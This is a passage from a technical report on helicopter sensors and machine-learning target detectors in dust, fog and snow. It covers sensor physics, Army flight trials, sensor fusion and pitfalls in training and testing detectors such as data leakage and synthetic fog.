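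With the same number of pixels, a sensor with finer angular resolution has a narrower field of view. At 0.1 milliradian per pixel, a sensor 640 pixels wide covers only 3.7 degrees, which is poorly suited to a crew who need to see the whole landing zone. Finer resolution also spreads motion blur over more pixels. At this resolution, a turn of 2 degrees a second blurs a 10-millisecond exposure across three or four pixels.

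Resolution can't make up for lost contrast. In the earlier example, with thermal extinction of 2.6 per kilometre, about half a percent of the contrast survives 2 kilometres. A truck 4 °C warmer than the road would appear only 0.02 °C warmer in the image, less than the noise of many thermal cameras, however many pixels it covered. Training a detector on foggy images may help it use faint contrast, but wouldn't help with contrast this far below the noise.

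### What defeats each sensor

| Sensor | What it records | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible camera | Reflected light | Darkness, glare and nearly all obscurants |
| Image intensifier | Amplified moonlight, starlight and near-infrared light | Very dark nights, bright lights in view and nearly all obscurants |
| Mid-wave infrared camera | Heat at 3 to 5 micrometres | Thermal crossover, large fog droplets, coarse dust, reflected sunlight and humid air at long range |
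| Long-wave infrared camera | Heat at 8 to 12 micrometres | Thermal crossover, large fog droplets, coarse dust and blowing snow |
| Ladar (also called lidar) | Reflections of its own laser pulses | Dust, fog and snow, which block the pulses and also reflect them |
| Millimetre-wave radar | Reflections of its own radio waves | Rain, and objects that are small or reflect the waves elsewhere |

Image intensifiers help in darkness but not in dust. They work close to visible wavelengths, so a cloud that blocks a person's view also largely blocks the view through the goggles. Armies still buy them in quantity. In April 2026, L3Harris announced a seven-year U.S. Army contract worth up to $465 million for binocular goggles that use intensifiers, and called them "all-weather" (L3Harris, 2026). Intensifying light doesn't stop fog from scattering it, so a buyer should take "all-weather" to mean that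 the goggles survive rain, or ask for evidence that they work in fog.

Neither thermal band is best in all conditions. Mid-wave cameras show hot engines well, and their shorter wavelength gives a sharper image through a lens of the same size. Long-wave cameras suit cold scenes and usually lose less signal in moist air. In the Dutch mist and fog, water vapour and other gases alone caused extinction of about 0.5 per kilometre in the mid-wave band and 0.25 in the long-wave band. At those rates, about 37 percent of mid-wave radiation and 61 percent of long-wave radiation remains after 2 kilometres, before counting losses to droplets.

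Dust weakens a ladar pulse both on the way to the target and on the way back. Ladar usually works at a wavelength close to that of visible light, so if a camera keeps 10 percent of a target's contrast at 300 metres, only about 1 percent of the laser light survives the round trip. The dust also reflects the pulse, and software has to separate those returns from real obstacles.

Radar waves also make a round trip but lose little power in dust or fog. However, radar shows less detail than a long-wave camera. The narrowest beam an antenna can form has an angular width, in radians, of roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For a 94-gigahertz radar with an antenna 30 centimetres across, the beam is about 5 metres wide at a range of 500 metres. A long-wave camera with a 10-centimetre lens can resolve about 5 centimetres at that distance. The radar can therefore detect an object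 ahead but cannot easily distinguish a truck from a hut.

A longer wavelength does not always penetrate better. Stewart (1981) noted in *Comparison Of Near-Millimeter Wave And Infrared Propagation Under Conditions Of Low Visibility* that water vapour weakens radiation more near 1 millimetre than near 10 micrometres. Radar designers use 94 gigahertz partly because air absorbs less at that frequency than at neighbouring ones.

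### What the Army found in flight

In September 2016 pilots flew a research Black Hawk with several terrain and obstacle sensors into heavy brownout at Yuma, making 64 landings and 55 precision hovers. *Degraded Visual Environment Mitigation (DVE-M) Program, Yuma 2016 Flight Trials in Brownout* (Szoboszlay, Davis and colleagues, 2017) reports that all 64 landings were safe and within 22 feet (6.7 metres) of the target point, with an average error of 5.8 feet (1.8 metres). The pilots also broke off six approaches or hovers because of their own flying, and climbed away safely.

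The landings are good evidence that the display cues and flight controls worked, but much weaker evidence of whether a crew would have found an unexpected wire. Pilots followed speed cues on their displays towards the landing point and reported having little attention to spare for the sensor image. Engineers had written software to guide the approach using sensor data, but the crews did not use it because the sensors produced too many false returns.

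The same aircraft went to Europe in February 2017 with a 94-gigahertz radar, a ladar and a long-wave infrared camera. Fujizawa, Szoboszlay and colleagues reported 25 flights totalling 30.5 hours, including ferry and checkout flights, in *Degraded Visual Environment Mitigation Program NATO Flight Trials*. At Manching in Germany, the hosts built a 100-by-100-metre obstacle field with poles, wires, a fence, a parked helicopter and an armoured personnel carrier. The team then flew in the Swiss Alps to test the sensors in whiteout.

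| Condition | Ladar | Radar | Long-wave infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Obscured | No effect | Reduced |
| Light rain | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Light whiteout | Obscured | No effect | Obscured |

These results fit the physics, since fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than the radar's wavelength, while raindrops are often a millimetre or two across, close to that wavelength. In heavy fog, a 30-metre control tower disappeared from the ordinary camera's image. The ladar got no useful returns from it, the radar showed it in very little detail, and the infrared camera showed its outline.

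In Switzerland the radar penetrated both the blowing snow and the snow on the ground, and it received returns from the soil underneath. During a landing, a display built from those returns could show the surface as lower than the snow the helicopter will touch. The infrared image was poor there even in clear air because temperatures in the scene differed so little, and blowing snow then washed it out.

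The samples were small, with fog on one flight and light rain on one day, and the Swiss valley had only huts and fence posts for the sensors to detect. Fujizawa and colleagues warned that the equipment might perform better than these results show, because mostly clear weather kept the engineers from retuning the sensors between attempts. The team also set off smoke grenades at Manching, but its summary of sensor performance has no entry for smoke.

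Radar works in fog and snow, but it isn't necessarily a good sensor for marking targets. The display showed radar and ladar returns as coloured dots, from which pilots could usually identify only large objects, such as the parked helicopter. The pilots judged the display in clear weather, when the ladar supplied the finest detail.

A more recent Army system instead combines lidar and long-wave infrared cameras with a terrain database, according to TWZ's *Army Black Hawk Spotted With New Sensor That Sees What Pilots Can’t*. Both kinds of sensor failed in the Swiss whiteout. If the system has no radar, it must depend in thick snow or dust on the database and earlier lidar data, both of which may be out of date.

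### Combining sensors

No single sensor works in all conditions, so designers combine several, an approach called fusion. In early fusion, software merges the raw measurements, for example by adding a thermal value to every pixel of a colour image, and one detector processes the result. In middle fusion, each sensor's data goes through separate early layers of a neural network, which then combines the feature maps from those layers. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software compares the bounding boxes the detectors produce.

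Early fusion can find targets that late fusion misses. Suppose a truck stands out from the noise by a factor of 2 in each of two images, and a detector needs a factor of 2.5. Both detectors miss the truck, so late fusion has no detections to combine. If the noise in the two images is independent, averaging them first raises the factor to about 2.8, which is enough to detect the truck. But late fusion is easier to test because evaluators can score each detector separately. It also allows one detector to keep working if the other sensor fails. Middle fusion falls between these, and a network that has learned to rely on both sensors may behave unpredictably when one goes blank.

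Late fusion also needs a rule for when sensors disagree. If two detectors each find 80 percent of targets and raise 10 false alarms an hour, with independent errors, marking everything that either one reports finds 96 percent of targets, with up to 20 false alarms an hour. Requiring both to report a target removes most of the false alarms but lowers the detection rate to 64 percent. The stricter rule would have left out a flat plate in the Manching obstacle field, which showed as a dark patch in the infrared image but gave no radar or ladar return.

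Misalignment can undo the benefit of fusion. An error of 1 milliradian between two sensors shifts one image by 2 metres at a range of 2 kilometres, nearly the width of a vehicle. Early fusion would then blend a truck in one image with bare road in the other. Timing matters just as much. If one image arrives a tenth of a second late while the aircraft turns at 2 degrees a second, the shift at that range is 7 metres. Late fusion can allow for such errors by matching boxes that are only close together, but it may then pair a truck with the car beside it.

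Combining sensors that share a weakness helps less than their separate scores suggest. A visible camera and a ladar, for example, both perform poorly in fog. Suppose each misses 5 percent of obstacles in clear air and 65 percent in fog, and one obstacle in five is in fog. Each then misses 17 percent overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of about 3 percent. But if their misses are independent only within each condition, the pair actually miss about 9 percent of obstacles overall and 42 percent in fog. A maker who quotes the product of the overall miss rates therefore understates the risk in fog, the condition for which the buyer wanted a second sensor.

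The European trials produced some less predictable faults. A new fusion algorithm, which worked with whole objects instead of individual points, made the image worse, so the team went back to the old one. Satellite positioning lost accuracy because a cryptographic key had expired at the new year. Some obstacles that were obvious in the infrared image had no radar or ladar dots on them. Red dots also appeared suddenly where there was no obstacle while pilots were hovering, and the pilots called this "disturbing". In Switzerland, newly fitted skis kept pressing the switches that signal to the flight controls that the helicopter has landed, so the team had to disable an automatic landing function.

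None of these faults came from fog or snow, and testing each sensor alone in a fog chamber would not have revealed them. Fujizawa and colleagues recommended that the fusion software report how well each sensor is working and how much confidence to place in the combined result. This is especially important when a terrain database fills in the background, because the picture can look complete even when the live sensors are returning almost nothing.

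Fusion is also reaching aircrew goggles. *C5ISR Center researchers deliver improved night-vision tech for air crews* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes goggles that combine image intensifiers with a thermal sensor, which the Army adapted from a model for ground soldiers. They are meant for crew chiefs, medics and door gunners, who look for people and obstacles from the sides of the aircraft. The Army flew them on a test Black Hawk and took them to a deploying aviation brigade for an assessment, but the article gives no detection figures. The combination should help in darkness, because the thermal sensor doesn't need starlight, and during thermal crossover, because the intensifier doesn't depend on heat. Coarse dust or large fog droplets can still make both sensors ineffective.

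### Night vision with AI enhancement

Another approach is to keep an inexpensive digital camera and improve its dark images with a neural network. The U.S. Army and Air Force have tested such software from Deepnight, a Californian company, since 2025. Shephard's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reported that the latest trials took place in April 2026, at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana and the Barry M. Goldwater Range in Arizona. A company announcement, Content Engine's *Picogrid and Deepnight Bring AI-Enabled Digital Night Vision*, reports a tenfold gain in sensor sensitivity and a $1.7 million defence contract to prove the technology for protecting bases.

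A tenfold gain from software is easy to misinterpret, because software can't collect more light. In near-darkness a pixel might receive an average of four photons per frame. Photons arrive at random, so the count typically varies by about two either way, and the signal is only twice the noise. Ten times the light would raise that ratio to about 6.3. Adding ten successive frames has the same effect, but at 30 frames a second this takes a third of a second. A walking person moves about half a metre in that time and blurs. A neural network can do better than plain averaging by using patterns learned from other images, but it risks adding detail that isn't there.

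Such enhancement addresses darkness, and buyers shouldn't expect the same gain in dust or fog. When fog has reduced a truck's contrast to 2 percent, brightening the image brightens the fog along with the truck, and stretching the contrast also amplifies the noise. A network can produce a more attractive picture without making any more people detectable, so a convincing trial would put people and vehicles at known positions in measured light and compare how many of them observers or a detector found, and how many false alarms occurred, with the software on and off.

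## Training a detector on degraded imagery

A detector can use the contrast a sensor preserves in dust or fog only if it has learned what targets look like at that contrast. It learns this from labelled examples, but very few public military examples exist, and almost none show bad weather. Developers try to compensate by reusing models trained on colour photographs, adding simulated fog to images, rendering artificial scenes, or cleaning up images before detection. Each of these methods can raise test scores, but a higher score indicates better detection in flight only if the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter.

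### Ten vehicles in one valley

The main public source is the U.S. Army's algorithm-development image database. DSIAC, an American defence information centre, distributes it with weather records and the calculated temperature difference between each target and its background. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes it as one of the largest public collections of mid-wave infrared images. It covers ten types of vehicle, plus people on foot. Each vehicle drove alone around a circle 100 metres across while a camera filmed it in one-minute videos, by day and by night, from distances of 1 to 5 kilometres. The database has about 367,000 infrared frames, but they come from only about 200 videos.

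All the images in the database show the same valley of dry scrub. In *Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields*, Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi (2023) note that the targets were unobstructed and the conditions favourable. A detector trained only on this database therefore can't learn what a truck looks like in brownout or in a forest.

Other public datasets are narrow in different ways. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes one with 3,000 mid-wave images, all of drones and birds within 800 metres. DSIAC has publicly asked for infrared imagery taken from the air, the view a helicopter crew would need, ideally with labels and weather data.

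### How neighbouring frames inflate a score

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) modified YOLOv5, one of a widely used family of fast detectors, to find small objects in the Army images. They trained it on four vehicle types at distances from 1 to 2.5 kilometres, using 70 percent of the frames for training and the rest for validation and testing. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 99.6 percent at those distances, but 37.7 percent at 3 kilometres, a distance absent from the training data. At 3 kilometres, the T-72 tank scored highest, at 62 percent, and the pickup truck lowest, at 16 percent.

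The 99.6 percent figure is a poor guide to performance because the test frames came from the same videos as the training frames. A vehicle driving at 10 miles an hour moves about 15 centimetres between frames, or roughly one pixel at a range of 1 kilometre. If developers shuffle the frames of a video and train on 70 percent of them, 91 percent of the remaining frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The detector can then score well by memorising the video, a problem engineers call leakage.

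Some of the drop at 3 kilometres occurred because the vehicles looked smaller there than in any training image, rather than because of leakage. Poster and colleagues largely removed this size effect by training at whole kilometres and testing at both those distances and the ones in between. The table shows the results for the small version of YOLOv5 on eight vehicle types.

| Distance (km) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
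|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos used in training | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| mAP (%) | 100 | 97 | 100 | 45 | 100 | 77 | 93 | 19 | 76 |

If only target size mattered, the score at 4.5 kilometres would fall between 93 and 76 percent, but it was 19 percent. The 76 percent score at 5 kilometres is also suspicious. The average target there was about 12 pixels wide and 4 high, so only two line pairs fit across its narrow side. Johnson's observers needed four line pairs to recognise a vehicle, so the detector had probably memorised much of what it appeared to recognise.

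The detector did worse at 2.5 kilometres than at 3.5, although the targets were larger. The background is probably the reason, because the camera's view at 3.5 kilometres was the same as at 3 and 4, while the view at 2.5 was new to the detector. To check, Poster and colleagues cut out a vehicle that the detector had found and pasted copies elsewhere in the same image. The detector missed most of the copies unless they were pasted with a 100-by-100-pixel patch of the original background.

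They then built a network that bases each prediction on a much smaller part of the image, so that it has less background to memorise. This raised the score to 67 percent at 2.5 kilometres and 27 percent at 4.5 kilometres, but each image took 46 milliseconds to process instead of 2.5 milliseconds. Among the standard networks, the largest version of YOLOv5 did worse than the small one at every unseen distance.

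Developers can prevent the simplest leakage between training and test data by putting all frames of a video in one set or the other. A fairer test would also use sites, days and individual vehicles that are not in the training data, unlike the Army's 2025 trial on vehicle hulks. EASA's guidance for civil aircraft also calls for test data independent of the training data.

### Starting from colour photographs

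Because infrared images are scarce, most developers fine-tune a network, which means they take one already trained on a large set of colour photographs and continue training it on infrared. Edges and outlines look similar enough in both for some of the earlier learning to carry over. But a thermal image shows heat, so a bright patch may be an engine rather than a pale surface. SPIE's *A Comparison of Target Detection Algorithms Using DSIAC ATR Algorithm Development Data* warns that algorithms trained on colour images do not transfer readily to infrared.

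Safdar and colleagues got slightly better results by training from scratch than by fine-tuning. But they gave the model trained from scratch 100 passes through the data and the fine-tuned model only 40, so the comparison is weak evidence that training from scratch works better.

Fine-tuning can also make a detector more fragile. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, started with detectors trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned them on infrared images. They then altered the infrared test images in 14 ways, including noise, blur, artificial fog and loss of contrast. Their remedy was to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks:

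$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{colour}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{infrared}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a weight of 0.8 in the colour network and 0.4 in the infrared network becomes 0.6. Averaging makes sense because the infrared network started from the colour network's weights, so corresponding weights still have similar functions. The single merged network runs as fast as either original.

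The table shows the average precision (%) of one detector design on surveillance-camera images of pedestrians, with each alteration at its strongest setting.

| Test images | Colour network, unchanged | Fully fine-tuned | Only output layers retrained | Average, λ = 0.5 | Average, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 71 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 94 |
| Motion blur | 26 | 78 | 77 | 87 | 81 |
| Artificial fog | 60 | 51 | 87 | 85 | 90 |
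| Artificial snow | 34 | 13 | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Loss of contrast | 47 | 0 | 52 | 11 | 51 |
| Mean of all 14 alterations | 41 | 56 | 71 | 75 | 76 |

The fully fine-tuned detector did worse in fog, in snow and at low contrast than one trained without any infrared images. Averaging helped a great deal overall, but the default $\lambda$ of 0.5 still failed almost completely at low contrast, which is the main effect of dust and fog. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.2 reduced the score on unaltered images by two points but raised it at low contrast by 40, so it is clearly the better setting for degraded visual environments. A developer who uses test results to choose $\lambda$ needs new images for the final test, because reusing the same ones would be a form of leakage.

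The alterations were all simulated, in a kind of test first devised for colour photographs. The simulated loss of contrast may be unrealistically easy to fix. Poster and colleagues stretch each Army image so that its darkest pixel becomes black and its brightest white, which would probably undo much of that loss. Stretching would help less in real dust, where it also amplifies the camera's noise. The strongest settings are also extreme, and on images from car-mounted cameras with milder alterations, the fully fine-tuned detector beat the colour network in both fog and low contrast.

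### Adding fog to clear images

Developers can also train the detector on artificially degraded copies of clear images. The boxes that people drew on the clear images remain correct, so each image can yield many labelled examples at almost no cost. The usual formula for fog is the atmospheric scattering model, which computes the brightness $I$ of each foggy pixel from its clear brightness $J$:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

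Here $t$ is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera from distance $d$, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $\beta$ is the extinction coefficient, written as $\sigma$ in the earlier transmission law. Suppose a truck has brightness 0.6, the road 0.4 and the fog 0.5, and a quarter of the light reaches the camera. The truck's brightness in the image is then 0.525 and the road's is 0.475, so the difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05.

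The formula leaves out several things that make targets hard to detect through real obscurants, the most important of which is probably noise. Suppose a truck is 40 grey levels brighter than the road and the camera's noise is 2 levels. In real fog that passes 5 percent of the contrast, the truck stands out by 2 levels and the noise is still about 2, so the truck is barely visible. Computed fog reduces the noise already in the image along with the contrast. The truck again stands out by 2 levels, but the noise is now only 0.1, and a network can learn to amplify the remaining contrast. Adding noise after the fog would correct this.

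The formula also ignores the blurring that Redman and colleagues measured in fog. Developers usually apply it with one value of $\beta$ for the whole scene, so it does not reproduce swirling brownout dust or the edge of a smoke plume, which can look like an object. In thermal images the obscurant emits its own heat, so $A$ is not constant either, and hot smoke may be brighter than the vehicle behind it. A value of $\beta$ that suits a colour camera will usually be wrong for a thermal one.

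*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested training on degraded imagery, using colour video of drones filmed from the ground. It compared a YOLOv5 detector trained on clear images with one trained on an equal mix of clear and artificially foggy images. The 91 test videos were separate from the training videos, and every foggy copy stayed in the same set as its original. The table shows four of the ten fog densities. The contrast figures were calculated with the study's formula at the full frame size.

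| β | Contrast left at image centre | Probability of detection, clear-trained | Probability of detection, fog-trained | Precision, clear-trained | Precision, fog-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 75% | 86% | 87% | 94% |
| 0.07 | 5% | 38% | 82% | 73% | 93% |
| 0.09 | 2% | 19% | 76% | 32% | 90% |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 1% | 25% | 9% | 52% |

Training on foggy images improved detection at every fog density. In clear weather, it lowered mAP from 56.7 to 51.5 percent, averaged over a range of overlap thresholds. At the usual threshold of 0.5, mAP fell only from 95.6 to 93.8 percent, so most of the loss came from boxes that fitted less tightly, which matters little to an operator who looks at the marked spot. More importantly, false reports rose from 2.9 to 5.4 percent of all reports in clear weather, although this varied between training runs.

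These gains are probably larger than real fog would allow. The fog-trained detector had been trained on images made with the same formula and ten fog densities as the test images. It also found 76 percent of drones when only 2 percent of the contrast was left, which would be expected if the simulated fog had suppressed the noise along with the drone.

Levy Birkental and colleagues had no distances for the objects in the video, so they based $d$ on each pixel's distance from the centre of the image. This makes the fog thickest in the middle and clear at the corners. At the highest density, even a black object at the centre would differ from a white background by only about half a grey level, so the remaining detections probably came from drones nearer the edges.

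The study concludes that most of the loss occurs in light to moderate fog, but its lightest fog is already thick, leaving 11 percent of the contrast at the centre. A target 300 metres away in 500-metre visibility keeps about as much. In a separate check with uniform fog, the lightest setting left about 36 percent of the contrast, and the clear-trained detector's mAP fell only from about 57 to 49 percent. A maker who claims that a detector works in "light fog" should state how much contrast the fog leaves.

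Noise and blur are easy to add in the same way, but their strength should match the camera and the aircraft's motion. Some standard alterations do harm. Safdar and colleagues limited alterations that shrink the image, because distant targets already cover only a few pixels.

### Rendering infrared scenes

Adding computed fog to an image changes the weather but not the vehicle or the viewing angle. To vary those, developers can render artificial scenes from three-dimensional models, which allow any view and provide an exact box around each target. However, heat is difficult to simulate accurately in these scenes.

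d’Acremont, Fablet and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems*, trained classifiers entirely on rendered images and tested them on 40,000 real ones. Their first set of renderings gave vehicles flat, uniform hot spots. The second modelled how heat spreads across each surface, and the third corrected the heat patterns using real infrared images. Their best network identified vehicles 6 percent better after training on the second set than on the first, and 15 percent better after training on the third. The second and third sets were the same size, so the extra gain came from more accurate heat patterns and not from more images. The network received images already centred on the target, however, so the experiment tested naming vehicles and not finding them.

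More realistic training images don't always produce a better detector. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) trained a small detector on night images from the Army database that showed vehicles from the front and rear, then tested it on side views. With real images alone, the detector reached an mAP of 90.0 percent. Adding 9,000 side views rendered in a game engine raised it to 94.6 percent.

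The detector still confused some vehicles, so the researchers hid parts of each image at random to see which parts its decisions depended on. It was mistaking the hot engine of an anti-aircraft gun for the hot exhaust of an armoured personnel carrier. Making the engine darker in the renderings than it really is made the detector rely on it less and raised the mAP to 95.7 percent. With a more realistic surface on a civilian car as well, the mAP rose to 96.1 percent.

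The last 1.5 points may partly reflect tuning to the test images, because Mital and colleagues computed these maps of influential pixels on them. They split the images by viewing angle partly to reduce leakage, which was better than shuffling frames, but the training and test images still showed the same vehicles in the same valley. Neither rendering study measured detection through dust or fog. Rendering could in principle model both better than the scattering formula, because the software has the distance to every surface, but someone would still have to measure how real dust clouds appear in thermal images.

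### Cleaning the image before detection

Another option is to leave the detector alone and remove the fog first. If software can estimate $t$ and $A$, it can run the scattering model backwards:

$$J = \frac{I - A}{t} + A$$

When only a tenth of the light from a truck reaches the camera, restoring the image multiplies both the remaining contrast and the noise by ten, so the truck stands out from the noise no better than before. Restoration can still help, because it returns the image to the range of brightness and contrast the detector was trained on. But it can also erase a target a few pixels across by treating it as noise.

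In *Degraded Infrared Small Object Detection via Degradation-Adapted Physics-Guided Restoration*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training a detector directly on degraded images with placing a restoration network in front of it. They used IR-HDSOD, a dataset they built from 128,000 pairs of clean and degraded infrared images. The degraded images have simulated fog and nonuniformity, a smooth false brightening across part of the image. A small detector trained directly on the foggy images had a mean average precision (mAP) of 30.4 percent. Adding a restoration network lowered this to 29.4 percent with one network and raised it to 31.2 and 40.0 percent with two others.

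Cleaner images did not always improve detection. One restoration network brought images with nonuniformity measurably closer to the clean originals, but mAP fell from 38.6 to 35.2 percent.

Lu and colleagues' own system estimates the type and severity of degradation, corrects each type in a separate branch, and passes the combined result to the detector. It reached 50.0 percent in fog and 58.0 percent with nonuniformity. But a method that adapts the detector without restoring the image reached 49.0 percent in fog. Lu and colleagues standardised the detector only for direct training and separate restoration, so some of the adapted method's score may come from using a different detector. Even so, the case for restoration over retraining is much weaker than the jump from 30 to 50 percent suggests.

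The test also suits Lu and colleagues' system unusually well, because one of the system's branches reverses the standard fog formula and the fog in the data set is simulated. They divided the images 8:1:1 between training, validation and testing, but do not say whether they kept all versions of a scene in the same set. If they did not, the scores include leakage. More than 90 percent of the labelled objects are aircraft and the rest are ships, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system detects trucks or people on the ground. They also showed results on a small collection of real degraded images from the internet, which they judged by eye.

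Restoration also takes time. The complete system processed about 14 images a second on a laptop with a graphics processor, so it would have to skip more than half the frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. A restoration step also needs a way to switch off automatically when the image isn't degraded. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite work in which applying fog removal to fog-free images increased false alarms.

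### Training on real dust, smoke and fog

None of these experiments tested a detector in real dust, smoke or fog. Medeiros and colleagues, Levy Birkental and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues measured performance only under synthetic degradation. The studies that used the Army database tested on real infrared images, but in clear conditions. All of these experiments provide reasonable evidence about which training methods are worth trying, but weak evidence about how many wires or vehicles a detector would find in brownout.

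Training on real degraded images avoids having to guess what the degradation looks like, because the images already contain the blur, noise and uneven cloud. But each brownout landing risks an aircraft and yields perhaps a minute of closely related frames. The images are also harder to label than those taken in clear air. Annotators may miss a truck that is too faint to see, and leaving it unlabelled trains the detector to ignore faint trucks.

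The automatic tracker that labelled the Army videos sometimes drifted off distant vehicles, so Poster and colleagues recalculated the bounding boxes from recorded positions. The same method would work in dust, provided the positions are accurate. An error of 2 metres shifts the box by nearly the width of a vehicle, so ordinary satellite positioning may not be accurate enough.

Frames in which dust completely hides the target are better left out of the training set, because training on them rewards the detector for guessing from the background, as it did in the Army's valley. They belong in the test set, however, because the crew will fly through the same dust and the detector's misses there count. If there are too few real dust flights for both training and testing, it makes sense to train on computed and rendered images and keep the real ones for testing.

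## Finding out how detection fails

Testing a detector on images from real dust flights gives a trustworthy overall score, but a buyer can't tell from that score which targets the detector misses or what it marks by mistake. Performance in some conditions can also be far below the average. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, but its figure dropped below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

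The table is a working list of failures for testers to look for.

| Failure | How it shows in the output | Check that reveals it | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a small, faint or partly hidden object | No mark, or a mark that comes and goes | Compare reports with recorded positions, by size, contrast and share visible | Crew who hit the obstacle; people whom the crew believe absent |
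| False alarm from a hot rock, burning debris, an animal or a dust edge | Marks where there is no target, often at the same time of day | Fly over target-free ground at several times of day and log the cause of each mark | Bystanders near the mark; crew who stop heeding marks |
| Confusing similar vehicles, or armed and unarmed people | A steady mark with the wrong label | Tabulate true classes against reported ones at each range | Friendly forces and civilians |
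| Relying on the background | Good scores at familiar sites and misses elsewhere | Film the same objects at new sites | Anyone in a place the training images did not cover |
| Enhancement that invents or erases detail | Objects that differ between the raw and enhanced images | Run the detector on both versions of a known scene | Crew and people on the ground |
| Sensor fault | False marks or gaps that stay in one part of the frame | Insert known faults and map where errors fall | Crew, who may see no sign of the fault |
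| Forcing an unfamiliar object into a known class | A confident label on something the model never learned | Test with object types left out of training | Civilians in ambulances, tractors or buses |

### Breaking down a good average

Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 targets in a test. The figures below are invented.

| | Clear air | Dust | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 543 of 560 (97%) | 126 of 140 (90%) | 669 of 700 (96%) |
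| People | 221 of 240 (92%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 231 of 300 (77%) |
| All targets | 764 of 800 (96%) | 136 of 200 (68%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

The detector found 77 percent of people across all weather conditions and 68 percent of all targets in dust. Both figures are poor, but only splitting the results by both target type and weather shows that it missed five out of six people in dust. With 60 people in that group, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 29 percent, which is still far too low.

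If testers divide those 60 people by range, posture and time of day, some groups will have only four or five people, and a bad result in one of them could be chance. It is better to choose the splits before seeing the results, and to check any surprising result on new images.

Results from real thermal imagery can vary just as much. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained a standard detector on long-wave infrared video and tested it on 60 other sequences. Only 3 percent of its detections were false, but it missed 54 percent of the drones.

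| Background | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Water | 12% |
| Sky | 22% |
| Mountains | 51% |
| Jungle | 58% |
| Buildings | 64% |
| Urban areas | 68% |

A test held only over water and open sky would have given a miss rate of about 18 percent, based on the number of frames in each group. The miss rate rose from 38 to 65 percent during thermal crossover, but Lenhard and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of crossover from that of the background because the conditions occurred together.

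### Missed objects

When a detector misses an object, the operator sees nothing to question, so testers can count misses only if they recorded where every object was. Small objects are the most obvious risk. The detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed 71 percent of targets smaller in area than 8 by 8 pixels, the area covered by one cell of its finest feature map. It missed 45 percent of those up to 16 by 16 pixels and 34 percent of those up to 32 by 32.

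For even larger targets, the miss rate went back up to 69 percent, probably because such targets made up no more than 1 percent of the labelled examples. A detector can therefore lose a drone as it comes closer, and testing only at long range would not show this.

Partly hiding an object also makes it smaller in the image. If each pixel spans 0.1 milliradian, a person standing 1 kilometre away is about 17 pixels high and 5 wide. Behind a chest-high wall, only about 5 by 5 pixels remain visible.

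People are hard to find even without a wall. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that a small standard detector found 55 percent of people in aerial thermal images from recordings kept out of training, with 0.14 false alarms per frame. At 30 frames a second, that would be about four false alarms every second before any filtering.

### False alarms

After a day in the sun, a rock can stay warmer than the soil for hours after sunset, and at long range it may cover as many pixels as a crouching person. Burning debris is brighter than most targets, animals are about as warm as people, and the edge of a dust cloud can form a sharp outline. In 1993, CRREL, the U.S. Army's cold regions laboratory, described how wind can change the thermal scene even when nothing has entered it. The wind moves long grass so that the camera sees first the sun-warmed tips and then the cooler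 stems.

An average over a whole day can hide such causes. If warm rocks raise the false alarm rate from one an hour to 12 for two hours after sunset, the daily average is still only about two an hour. Testers who log the time and cause of each false alarm will see the problem, and developers can then add images of warm rocks to the training set. Some developers do not examine false alarms this closely. Safdar and colleagues, whose detector scored 99.6 percent on familiar distances, did not analyse how its accuracy related to its false alarm rate.

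The detector in the drone study was wrong most often in scenes with buildings, where 11 percent of its reports were false. In some of these cases, it labelled aircraft as drones. It also marked characters in text the camera had printed over the image, such as the time. That error is unrelated to weather, and recording video without the text would prevent it.

### Wrong labels

Rodger, Connor and Robertson (2016), in *Classifying Objects in LWIR Imagery via CNNs*, trained a network on long-wave infrared images to tell apart people, land vehicles, helicopters, aeroplanes, drones and false alarms. It correctly classified 97.7 percent of 1,000 images set aside from the same collection. It did almost as well on video of a person walking along a country road.

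On a long-range video, the network's accuracy dropped to 54 percent, and all of its correct answers came from rejecting false alarms. It labelled 1,037 of the 1,038 land-vehicle detections as drones and the other as a false alarm. The vehicles covered so few pixels that, once enlarged, they no longer looked like those in the training images.

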